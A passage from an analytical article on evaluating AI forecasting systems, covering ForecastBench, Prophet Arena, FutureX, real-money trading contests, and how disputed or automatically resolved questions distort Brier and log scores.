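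Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus thinks it is fair to use the uncorrected results because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark before anyone knew how they would do. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

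The superforecasters also saw a market price for each of their 90 market questions, and they used these prices. One participant wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the prices don't explain how AI caught up with them. But both sides started from the same good forecast, which brings their scores closer together and makes differences in skill harder to see.

When Cassi's forecast for a market question is far from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Cassi can't simply be copying the price, because doing that would have scored about 71, and Cassi scored 76.6.

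The other entrants' methods are harder to determine. In one anonymous entry, red-lizard, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of ForecastBench's market questions are nearly settled, so any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on them. Leaving the price out of the prompt wouldn't prevent copying, because a system with web access can look it up.

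### Accuracy and added value

A forecast can be accurate without being useful to someone who already knows the market price. If an AI system gives an election candidate a 60% chance because it read that figure from a market, its forecast is as accurate as the market's but adds no information. The institute asked in July whether AI was as accurate as the superforecasters, while Dominus asked whether either of them improved on the market price. If both matched the price exactly, AI would be as accurate as the superforecasters, but neither would improve on the price.

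A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still add something. Suppose the market's forecasts miss the true probability by a mean squared error of 0.02, and an AI system that never sees the market misses it by 0.03. If their errors are independent, the simple average of the two has an error of

(0.02 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.0125,

which is better than either. Averaging the market with a copy of itself would leave the error at 0.02. The copier would rank higher than the independent system, but the independent system would be worth more to anyone who can see the price.

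A forecaster who scores below the copier line may therefore still know something the market doesn't, even though their forecast is a poor replacement for the price. To measure what the forecast adds, a researcher has to combine it with the price and check whether the combination scores better on new questions than the price alone.

Which measure matters depends on whether a market already forecasts the event. A bond trader can see the market's forecast of the next interest rate decision and needs a more accurate one. A charity that wants to know whether its vaccine project will meet its deadline has no market to consult, so it needs a system that is accurate without one. ForecastBench's tournament scores are of limited help to the charity because they don't show how accurate the leading systems would be without market forecasts.

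### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, whose account is the most detailed available, the newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onward and took steps to keep later knowledge out of the model. The AI performed as well as the market.

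The system's explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed the prediction market Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

Superforecasters have done better on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports an earlier *Financial Times* finding that they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept their forecast at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

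That example is less impressive than it sounds. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' advantage in Brier score was only 0.0064. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut isn't enough to show that it was. The Fed normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test can't have included many more than a dozen decisions. With so few decisions, the AI's tie with the market is also weak evidence that the two are equally good.

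Good Judgment also argues that if an AI starts from market trackers, its forecast will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. It contrasts this with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung towards an end to rate rises and the superforecasters rightly kept their forecast unchanged. But it's possible to start from the market price and still depart from it, as the superforecasters on ForecastBench did. The AI's forecast before the September 2025 meeting also differed from the market's, though in the wrong direction.

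Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, since any leaked news would have helped the AI. Differences between the markets may better explain why Cassi beat the market price on ForecastBench while this system only tied with it. Professional investors put large sums into interest rate futures and correct mistakes quickly. Many of ForecastBench's prices come from Manifold, where people bet play money, or from the Metaculus community, and these should be easier to improve on.

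## Benchmarks built on prediction markets: Prophet Arena, FutureX and trading contests

Several newer benchmarks draw on Kalshi and Polymarket, which have a steady supply of open questions and prices set by real-money trading. In Prophet Arena, models estimate probabilities for Kalshi's questions, while in Prediction Arena they receive money to trade with. FutureX takes most of its questions from ordinary websites.

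### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks 20 Kalshi events a day, favouring popular ones and a mix of topics. An event can have many yes/no contracts, such as one for each team that could win the NBA championship. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 contracts in total. Yang and colleagues average the Brier scores within each event first, so events with many contracts don't dominate the overall score.

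Models forecast each event several times, each time with half as long left as before. If an event closes in 16 days, they forecast with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days left. The researchers discard forecasts from the last three hours because these mostly depend on having the latest news.

A search program based on GPT-4o collects news before each forecast. Every model gets the same search results, along with Kalshi's current prices.

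| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Payout per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

The calibration error is the average gap, across ten bins of forecasts, between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, so a lower value is better.

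GPT-5's Brier score beat the market's by only 0.003, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.006. Models can also nearly tie the market more easily when they can see its prices. On a sample of 100 events, models given only the prices did almost as well on average as models given both prices and news.

About 76% of the events were about sports, which may also have helped. On ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues found that models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets and that almost all of their shortfall was on other topics. But Yang and colleagues got similar results after balancing the topics, so the visible price probably mattered more.

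Several models beat the market when an event was far off, but the market was the most accurate shortly before the event. Yang and colleagues think this is because traders absorb breaking news faster than models do. But the models could only use what the search program found, so some of their late disadvantage may come from the search.

### FutureX

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *FutureX* to test agents on a wider range of questions than prediction markets offer. The first version (*FutureX*, 2025) drew about 500 questions a week from 195 websites, including news sites, film charts, government statistics pages and stock exchanges. Most questions came from templates, such as which car would hold a certain rank on a Chinese car review site on a certain date. The researchers dropped most yes/no questions as too easy, which in one week cut the number of prediction-market questions from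 193 to 36.

In FutureX, agents search the web themselves and have up to 30 minutes per question. The questions resolve within a week. They fall into four difficulty levels, and the harder levels count for more of the overall score.

| Level | Type of question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick one of a few options | 10% |
| 2 | Pick all the correct options from a longer list | 20% |
| 3 | Open-ended, about something that changes slowly | 30% |
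| 4 | Open-ended, about something that changes quickly | 40% |

On numeric questions, the score is

1 − (error / σ)²,

with a minimum of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. If a share price has had a standard deviation of $4, a forecast that is off by $2 scores 0.75, and one that is off by $4 or more scores nothing. On ranking questions, an agent gets full marks for the exact order and otherwise at most 0.8, depending on how many of the right items it names.

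None of these scores uses a probability, so FutureX can't measure whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Level 3 may also test search more than forecasting. In one question, agents had to predict the top ten films on a ratings list. If the list barely changes in a week, an agent can do well by finding the current version.

In the first published results, from 20 July to 3 August 2025, Grok 4 had the highest overall score. Search helped most at Level 3. On the two easiest levels, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking did better without search than several agents that had it. (ByteDance researchers also lead the FutureX project.)

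The top five agents in Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* all use GPT-5.4, and their overall scores range from 45.3 to 60.9 out of 100. Milkyway came first, though MiroFlow narrowly beat it on Level 4. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), which introduces Milkyway, used FutureX's official scorer for that week. One week is a short test, and by June a different system, from Chai and colleagues, led the eight-week leaderboard.

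### The same evidence or free search

Those five agents all used GPT-5.4, so the 15-point gap between them must come from differences in how they search, what they remember and how they combine information, or from luck. Free search therefore tests the whole system, which is what a customer would buy, but it is a poor way to find out which model is best.

Prophet Arena gives every model the same evidence, which makes it possible to compare how they use it. Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning behind the forecasts on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it into an argument, while Gemini scored 3.19. Human graders checked 170 forecasts, and their grades differed from the grading model's by less than half a point on average.

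The drawback of a shared search is that a model gets no credit for searches it would have thought of itself. If the shared search misses the decisive fact, no model receives it. The ranking may also depend on the search service. When Tao and colleagues gave four models search results from Exa instead of Tavily, the correlation between the two rankings was zero. With only four models and mostly small gaps between them, that could be chance.

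Models given the same evidence can still differ in what they learned in training. On the latest replay benchmark from FutureSearch (2026), the models' training cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026. The company found no sign that the newest model, Claude Opus 5, had learned any outcomes in training, but it couldn't rule out that training on recent news helped the model search better.

Some tests give models only the question, with no other evidence. In one by Li and colleagues, the four Claude models beat the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033 on recent events. Li and colleagues also cite KalshiBench, a 2025 test by Nel that used 300 Kalshi questions. Frontier models were overconfident on it, and most did worse than the base rate. The good calibration on Prophet Arena may therefore come in large part from the prices and news that the models received.

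Even agents that can see the market price and search freely have trouble improving on it. In Murphy's backtest on 200 market questions, the best agent had a Brier Index of 83.8, compared with 81.5 for the market price, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers can reuse live questions after the outcomes are known. *ForeDreamer* (2026), for example, tests a forecasting system on 1,200 resolved Prophet Arena questions. This turns the live test into a backtest, so leakage becomes a risk again.

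### From a price to a profit

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys it at price m gains 1 − m if the event happens and loses m otherwise. If the true probability is p, the expected profit is

p(1 − m) − (1 − p)m = p − m.

A No contract costs 1 − m, ignoring fees, and its expected profit is m − p. The trader's own forecast is in neither formula and matters only because it determines which contract the trader buys and how many.

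Prophet Arena calculates payouts by betting $1 on each contract, on whichever side the forecast favours compared with the price. A payout of $1 per dollar would break even, and even GPT-5 fell short of that. Using the market price as the forecast returned 90 cents per dollar, so a trader with no special insight should expect to lose roughly 10% on these bets. GPT-5 seems to have done slightly better, but its interval overlaps with the market's.

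Yang and colleagues show with an example that a forecaster with a worse Brier score can earn more. An event has a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%.

| | Expected Brier score | Trade | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 45% | 0.2625 | Buys No at 50 cents | −10 cents |
| B, 90% | 0.33 | Buys Yes at 50 cents | +10 cents |
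| Market, 50% | 0.25 | None | 0 |

A's forecast is much closer to the truth than B's, but it is on the wrong side of the price. B exaggerates but buys the right contract. A forecaster makes a profit on average if its forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, but it beats the market's Brier score only if its forecast is closer to the true probability than the price is. B therefore makes a profit on average without beating the market's Brier score.

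With a fixed $1 bet, exaggeration also isn't penalized, because forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same purchase. Honest forecasters still get the best expected return, but exaggerators can match it, so this score is proper but not strictly proper.

### Bet sizing and a few large wins

The result changes if the size of the bet depends on the forecast. Yang and colleagues show that a trader who wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth should put a fraction f of the money on Yes, where f is the forecast probability, and the rest on No. At a market price of m for Yes, the trader's wealth is multiplied by f/m if the event happens and by (1 − f)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the trader's log score minus the market's, so the trader profits when the forecast scores better than the price.

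Suppose the forecasters in the example bet this way on ten similar events in a row, and six of the events happen, which is the most likely number.

| Forecast each time | Wealth after six Yes and four No outcomes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 122% of the starting amount |
| 45% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% |

B earned more than A with fixed bets but loses nearly all its money with these bets. It puts 90% of its money on Yes each time, so it loses 80% of its money whenever the answer is No.

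B's *average* wealth after ten bets would still be 4.4 times the starting amount. Nearly half of that average comes from the 0.6% chance that all ten events happen, which would multiply the money by 357. A strategy can therefore have a high average return even though most people who follow it lose money.

Fixed-size bets have a milder version of this problem. One dollar buys 100 contracts at 1 cent, so one successful long shot pays as much as 50 winning one-dollar bets at 50 cents. On Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4's average payout had a 95% interval of about ±10 cents, more than twice as wide as GPT-5's, which a few large wins could explain.

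### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Each model started with $10,000 and made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that all six models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket. Differences between the models can't explain that gap, although the questions they traded may have differed.

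A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on Kalshi than all six without having to forecast anything, because it made no trades there. Zhang and colleagues also report that it gained 6% on Polymarket, but over only three days. A version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, the highest share of any model. A high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit, since a trader who pays an average of 80 cents per contract and wins 71.4% of the time loses about 9 cents per contract on average.

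Trading costs can remove much of a forecaster's advantage. A contract with a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents has an expected profit of 10 cents. If the cheapest seller wants 53 cents and the exchange charges 2 cents, that profit falls to 5 cents. If only 200 contracts are for sale at 53 cents and the next seller wants 60, the trader can expect to make $10 in total, however good the forecast.

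Profit also depends on when the trader sells. Someone who buys a contract at 50 cents and sells it at 60 the next day makes 10 cents whether or not the event happens. This rewards predicting what other traders will do, which a Brier score does not measure.

Tao and colleagues simulated trades on ForecastGym's questions, including trading costs. Their program bet $1 whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. All four models lost money when the program sold at the next collection date, usually two days later, because prices tended to move away from their forecasts. Holding the contracts until the end reduced the losses. Gemini 3.8 Flash also made no significant profit when it could see the prices and choose its own trades.

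### Is profit the best final test?

Paleka and colleagues argue that profit is the strongest final test of a forecaster. Copying the market price can produce an excellent Brier score but no profit, and other traders have a financial incentive to exploit any systematic mistake. If a system still keeps making money from its forecasts, they must contain information that the price doesn't reflect.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit depends on timing, bet sizing and appetite for risk as well as forecasting accuracy. A trader can also profit without forecasting, for example by buying Yes on one exchange and No on another when the two together cost less than $1. And a trader can be right about an event but lose money because of a disputed resolution.

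A lack of profit is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even a perfect judge of probabilities can't make money when the market price is already accurate. Profit is therefore more useful as evidence that a forecaster has an advantage over a market than as a way to rank forecasters.

Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, compares models with the market without having them trade. Agents forecast Polymarket questions, and their Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus their own. An agent that copies the market price scores zero, just as it would make no profit by trading, but trading costs and bet sizes don't affect the score. Agents submit a coded version of their forecasts to a public blockchain and reveal the forecasts after the deadline, so they can't copy each other or change their answers. The published results come from a simulation, so they don't show how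 well real models forecast.

The benchmark's sample-size calculation is still useful. A test needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market. That advantage is large, because a forecaster who knew every true probability would achieve it only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points.

### What a fortune proves

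Reports of traders turning tiny sums into fortunes, such as $35 into $2 million, are selected cases, because people rarely hear about the traders who tried something similar and lost.

Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. Suppose 65,536 people each start with $35 and bet everything on a fair coin flip, 16 times in a row. On average, one of them will win all 16 flips without any skill and finish with about $2.3 million, which is the total that everyone put in. The others will lose everything.

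A fortune could of course come from skill, but the final amount alone doesn't show that. Even a trader with a real advantage needs many bets to prove it. If a trader buys contracts at 50 cents that have a true probability of 55%, the expected profit is 10 cents per dollar, but each $1 bet wins or loses a whole dollar. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this advantage reliably takes

(2.8 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 780

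independent bets. If fees halve the profit, it takes about 3,100.

A convincing record would therefore cover many hundreds of unrelated events, starting from a date the trader announced in advance. It would include every account the trader or developer used, including any that lost money and closed. For each trade, it would give the forecast, the price paid, the size of the bet and the fees. Readers could then check whether the trader would still have profited without the few largest wins, and whether the profit came from better forecasts or from something else, such as price differences between exchanges.

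Prediction Arena's record is too short to rank its models reliably. But it includes the losing accounts, so it is better evidence of how models trade than a story about one winner.

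## When the recorded answer is wrong: annulled, disputed and automatically resolved questions

Brier scores, log scores and trading profits all depend on the recorded answer. If that answer is wrong, a good forecast can get a bad score. Sometimes there is no right answer, because events didn't fit the question.

### Thirty annulled questions

In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its bot tournament, or about 9%. That is close to the site's historical rate, which *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 8%.

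Metaculus annuls a question when it is clear what happened but not how the question should resolve. The author may not have anticipated the outcome, or an unstated assumption may have failed, for example because a data source changed its methods. Metaculus also annuls some questions that could realistically resolve only one way. Suppose a question asks whether a government has a secret weapons programme. A leak could prove that it does, but it's hard to imagine what would prove that it doesn't. If the site scored such questions only when the answer was Yes, forecasters would score best by predicting 100%, whatever they believed.

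Annulments can cause a milder version of this bias on ordinary questions. Suppose an event has probability q, and the organisers annul a share a of the questions that would have resolved Yes and a share b of those that would have resolved No. Among the questions they score, the chance of a Yes is

q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)).

If q is 30% and the organisers annul half of the No questions but none of the Yes questions, the formula gives 46%. An honest forecaster who says 30% will look badly calibrated. If a and b are equal, the formula gives q, so annulling questions at random only makes the sample smaller.

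Annulments probably aren't random, because a question's assumptions tend to fail when something surprising happens. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions became unanswerable when a US government shutdown stopped the data collection it depended on. A forecaster who expected the shutdown got no credit for it. Dropping such questions favours forecasters who expect everything to carry on as usual.

A worst-case calculation shows that dropped questions can't explain the pros' win over the bots in the second quarter of 2025. Seven of the 100 questions Metaculus gave the pros were dropped, four of them because they were annulled. Even if the bots had won all seven by 200 points each, the pros' lead would only have shrunk from 20 points per question to 4.6.

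In spring 2026, only one of the 30 annulled questions was among the 100 that the pros answered. The annulments therefore barely affected the comparison with the pros, but they removed 13% of the questions that decided which bots made the team. If Metaculus had picked the pros' questions at random, we would expect about nine of them to have been annulled, and the chance of one or none would be less than one in a thousand. Metaculus may have checked those questions more carefully.

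### The Zelenskyy suit market

Polymarket settles its markets through an outside system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's crypto token, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposed answers, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

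Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. An anonymous complaint about the ruling, *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, quotes the market's rules. They required a photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source, but they did not define a suit.

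In late June Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it wasn't a matching set and he wore no tie. The dispute went to three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that over 92% of the voting power went against Yes each time, and the market resolved No on 8 July.

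Someone who had forecast 90% got a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01. ForecastBench's market score for the superforecasters is based on 57 questions. Over that many questions, this one ruling would worsen a forecaster's average by 0.014, which is three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters in August 2026.

Yet the ruling was fairly predictable. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that in May, UMA had settled the same question about a similar outfit and decided that it wasn't a suit. Leaving aside the chance of a suit that nobody would dispute, the probability of a Yes was

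P(he wears such an outfit) × P(the voters call it a suit).

If the first probability was 95% and the second 10%, the right forecast was 9.5%. A forecaster who knew exactly what Zelenskyy would wear but didn't know about the May ruling could easily have said 90%. Traders understood that they were betting on the ruling, and more than 57% of the market's $242 million in volume came in the last six days, when nothing else was left to predict.

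A year later, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran got stuck over whether an interim agreement met its requirement of permanent peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

A clearly worded question can still be recorded with the wrong answer. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* describes a baseball market that recorded a win for the Dodgers after the Astros had beaten them 18–1. In other cases the possible answers don't fit what happened. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship ended with two winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's system could accept only one, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

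Wen and colleagues found disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. The share of wrong answers could be higher or lower, because a disputed answer may be right and some wrong answers go unchallenged.

### What random errors do to honest forecasts

The baseball mistake is the easier kind to analyse, because it could have happened to any game. Suppose the organisers record the wrong answer on a random share e of yes/no questions. An event with true probability q gets recorded as Yes if it happens and they get it right, or if it doesn't happen and they get it wrong. The chance of a recorded Yes is therefore

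q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

A proper score rewards forecasters for predicting the recorded answer, so this is now the best forecast. With an error rate of 3%, a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely should say about 96%. That earns an expected log score of −0.166, against −0.191 for an honest 99%. (Without errors, the honest forecast would earn −0.056.)

| True probability | Best forecast with 3% errors | Cost of honesty in log score | Cost of honesty in Brier score |
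|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.8% | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 87.6% | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 0.025 | 0.0009 |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 0.077 | 0.0009 |

Forecasters who report their actual probability q, without adjusting for the chance e that the recorded answer is wrong, have an expected loss of e²(1 − 2q)² in the Brier score, which is never more than e². In the log score, the expected loss keeps growing as the forecast approaches certainty. At a forecast of 99%, it is 2.5 head-to-head points, twice the gap between the pros and the bots in spring 2026, although this applies only to questions where someone is that confident.

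Errors in the recorded answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an event is 99% likely, and one forecaster gives it 99% while another gives it 95%. The first forecaster leads by an average of 2.5 head-to-head points if every answer is recorded correctly, but trails by 2.4 if 3% are recorded wrongly. With the same errors, the second forecaster also leads on the Brier score, but by less than 0.001.

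Someone who knew every outcome and always answered 0% or 100% would still miss a perfect score on such a test, because some recorded answers are wrong. Their Brier score would be 0.03, or 82.7 on the Brier Index. As forecasters improve, a growing share of their remaining error will come from mistakes in the answer key, although FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* calls its automatically resolved benchmark impossible to saturate.

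One wrongly recorded answer can have a large effect on a small comparison. If the pros gave 95% to an event that happened, the bots gave 85%, and Metaculus recorded a No, the bots would gain 110 points instead of losing 11. That would change the average over 99 questions by 1.2 points, which is nearly the whole gap between bots and pros in spring 2026. The mistake wouldn't affect the comparison if both sides had given 95%.

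This assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A resolver that searches the web for evidence is probably more likely to miss an event than to report one that didn't happen. If it misses a share e of the events that happen and makes no other mistakes, the best forecast is (1 − e)q, and forecasters who lean towards No gain an advantage.

### MiniBench and questions written by machines

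Besides its seasonal tournaments, Metaculus runs a series called MiniBench, in which software both writes and resolves the questions. Each round lasts two weeks, with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Metaculus wants to give developers quick feedback and make it easier for newcomers to start. It expects the results to be "slightly noisier" and acknowledges on its *MiniBench* page that the faster format sacrifices some length, diversity and quantity of questions.

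Before the spring 2026 season, Metaculus said the series took its questions from public sources such as economic statistics, Google Trends and share prices, and that questions written by language models would follow. Looking up a published number leaves little room for interpretation, but a program that reads the wrong column can record the wrong answer for a whole batch of questions, and errors that occur together don't average out.

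A round also has only 60 questions. Given the standard deviations from the comparisons between pros and bots, the smallest gap it could reliably detect is between 7 and 15 points, so a developer can use MiniBench to find out that a bot is broken, but not to choose between two good prompts.

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a more ambitious system that writes questions about the news. An agent reads an article or company forecast, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another agent adds precise resolution criteria, and further agents check whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Without the search, models wrote questions such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

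Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent then resolved these questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. One answer was wrongly yes, one was wrongly no, and the system should have annulled the other two questions. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% from this check, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

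They also estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, and present this as better than Metaculus's 8%. The evidence for that is weak, because the interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's rate. Their questions also all resolved within about three months, which left less time for assumptions to fail. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8% of them as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

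Good Judgment complains that when it tried using AI to write questions, the questions presupposed data that didn't exist. Bosse and colleagues' expert would have annulled three questions, two of them for this reason. Filtering seems to make the problem rare but not to eliminate it.

### How often automatic resolvers are wrong

Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a resolver based on Perplexity's search. Other tests found much higher error rates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for the answers people proposed to UMA. Kota had three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) vote on 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions, and they were right 83.4% of the time.

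| Resolver | Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People proposing answers to UMA | Prediction markets | 1.8% |
| Perplexity-based search | Generated questions | 1% to 5% |
| Bosse and colleagues' agents | Generated and filtered for easy resolution | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | Polymarket | 10.7% |
| Kota's three models | Kalshi | 16.6% |
| Kota's three models when unanimous and confident | 47% of the Kalshi questions | 2.1% |

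These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the questions and the search conditions differed too much. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that an agent was very certain it could resolve, and their resolvers could search repeatedly, while Kota's models got at most ten sources from a single search. Accuracy also varies with the type of question. In one study that the survey cites, a model got 99.7% of sports questions right, whereas Kota's models were right less than 67% of the time on questions about cryptocurrency and companies.

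Negative answers are often the hardest to establish. One question used by Bosse and colleagues was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of this and got the answer wrong, because a proper check required searching the Treasury's database. Agents also had trouble with long PDF files and with pages that load data only after a click.

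Gemini also rarely annulled questions. The system annulled only five of the 1,499, and Opus was responsible for all five, though it reviewed only the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If 3% of questions needed annulling, as in the expert's sample, the total should have been about 45.

Using the same model as forecaster and resolver adds a further risk, because it may misread a question the same way twice. Gemini 3 Pro, which resolved the questions, was also the best forecaster on this set, with a Brier score of 0.134 against GPT-5's 0.149. A shared misreading probably doesn't explain the lead. Only 4% of the answers were wrong, so Gemini would have needed to beat GPT-5 by an average of nearly 0.4 on those questions to gain its whole lead from them. A resolver from a different developer would still be safer.

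Wen and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling on 232 of 259 disputed questions, or 90%. The researchers relied on telling the model to search only for information from before the ruling, which may not have kept out later pages. Pages from before the ruling can also reveal the answer. For example, CryptoSlate reported that traders already put No at 98% on the day of the suit market's last review.

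### Does guessing the ruling count as forecasting?

Random errors in the recorded answers add only noise to the scores, since no forecaster can tell which answers the organisers will get wrong. But when a question's wording is disputed, some forecasters can predict the ruling, and a proper scoring rule rewards them for it.

Some of that skill clearly belongs in a forecasting test, because anyone who answers a question has to read its terms. Developers told Metaculus that misjudged resolution criteria and edge cases cause "catastrophic misses". GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle each question, according to its developer. A client who asks about the official unemployment rate would want that kind of care.

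Predicting how token holders will vote on the meaning of "suit" is useful to a Polymarket trader, but a government that asks about peace with Iran wants to know whether the fighting will resume, not how token holders will interpret the word "permanent". *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that large holders of UMA's token can also sway the votes, though UMA's co-founder has rejected claims of manipulation in the suit case. A benchmark intended to measure knowledge of world events should reward careful reading of the published terms and include as few questions like the suit market as possible.

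### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to name a precise source, such as a particular table from a statistics office. This prevents most arguments, but it makes the question depend on that source. If it disappears, Metaculus tries to find an equivalent, unless the question's terms forbid it. Requiring precise sources also pushes tournaments towards topics that already have good data, and away from wars and political crises.

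More detailed rules can cover more cases, but nobody can anticipate them all. When Wen and colleagues gave models only the rules and dates of Polymarket events, the best one identified which would end in a dispute 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models may have missed ambiguities that traders found once they had money at stake, so this result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that clear wording doesn't play a decisive role. A definition of "suit" would surely have helped in the dispute over whether Zelensky had worn one. Adding a definition after people have forecast can be unfair to them, though, so Metaculus prefers to clarify questions early. For a few very important questions, it appoints named people to decide the answer, which avoids annulment but makes forecasters predict those people's judgment.

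Double resolution works best when the resolvers make different mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. Kota's vote was right only 83% of the time, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, as some models changed correct answers in response to confident arguments from others.

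People are better at checking answers, but they are slow. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 questions the agents disagreed on would take about 28 hours, but would miss any wrong answers they agreed on. Checking a random sample of the unanimous answers would at least give an estimate of how common those errors are.

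Organisers can easily publish corrections while a leaderboard is still running, but doing so is awkward once they have paid out the prizes. Metaculus changes resolutions that turn out to be wrong, but it demands stronger evidence from people who complain only after a question has closed.

Capping extreme forecasts limits the damage from errors that nobody finds. Paleka and colleagues work out the best cap for the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A forecaster should stay between t and 1 − t, where

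t = 2e / (1 + 2e).

If 3% of recorded answers are wrong, the cap keeps forecasts between 5.7% and 94.3%. The average gain is only 0.0017 per question because few events are close to certain. The gain would be larger on a test full of nearly settled questions, but the cap would also do the most harm there, since it gives a 1% risk and a 5% risk the same score.

A gentler correction converts each forecast p to e + (1 − 2e)p before scoring it. Honest forecasts then earn the best expected score again, and a forecast of 99% still scores differently from one of 95%. However, the organisers would have to know the error rate e, which would have to be about the same for every question. Paleka and colleagues don't propose a corrected score, because it would require a model of the errors in each dataset.

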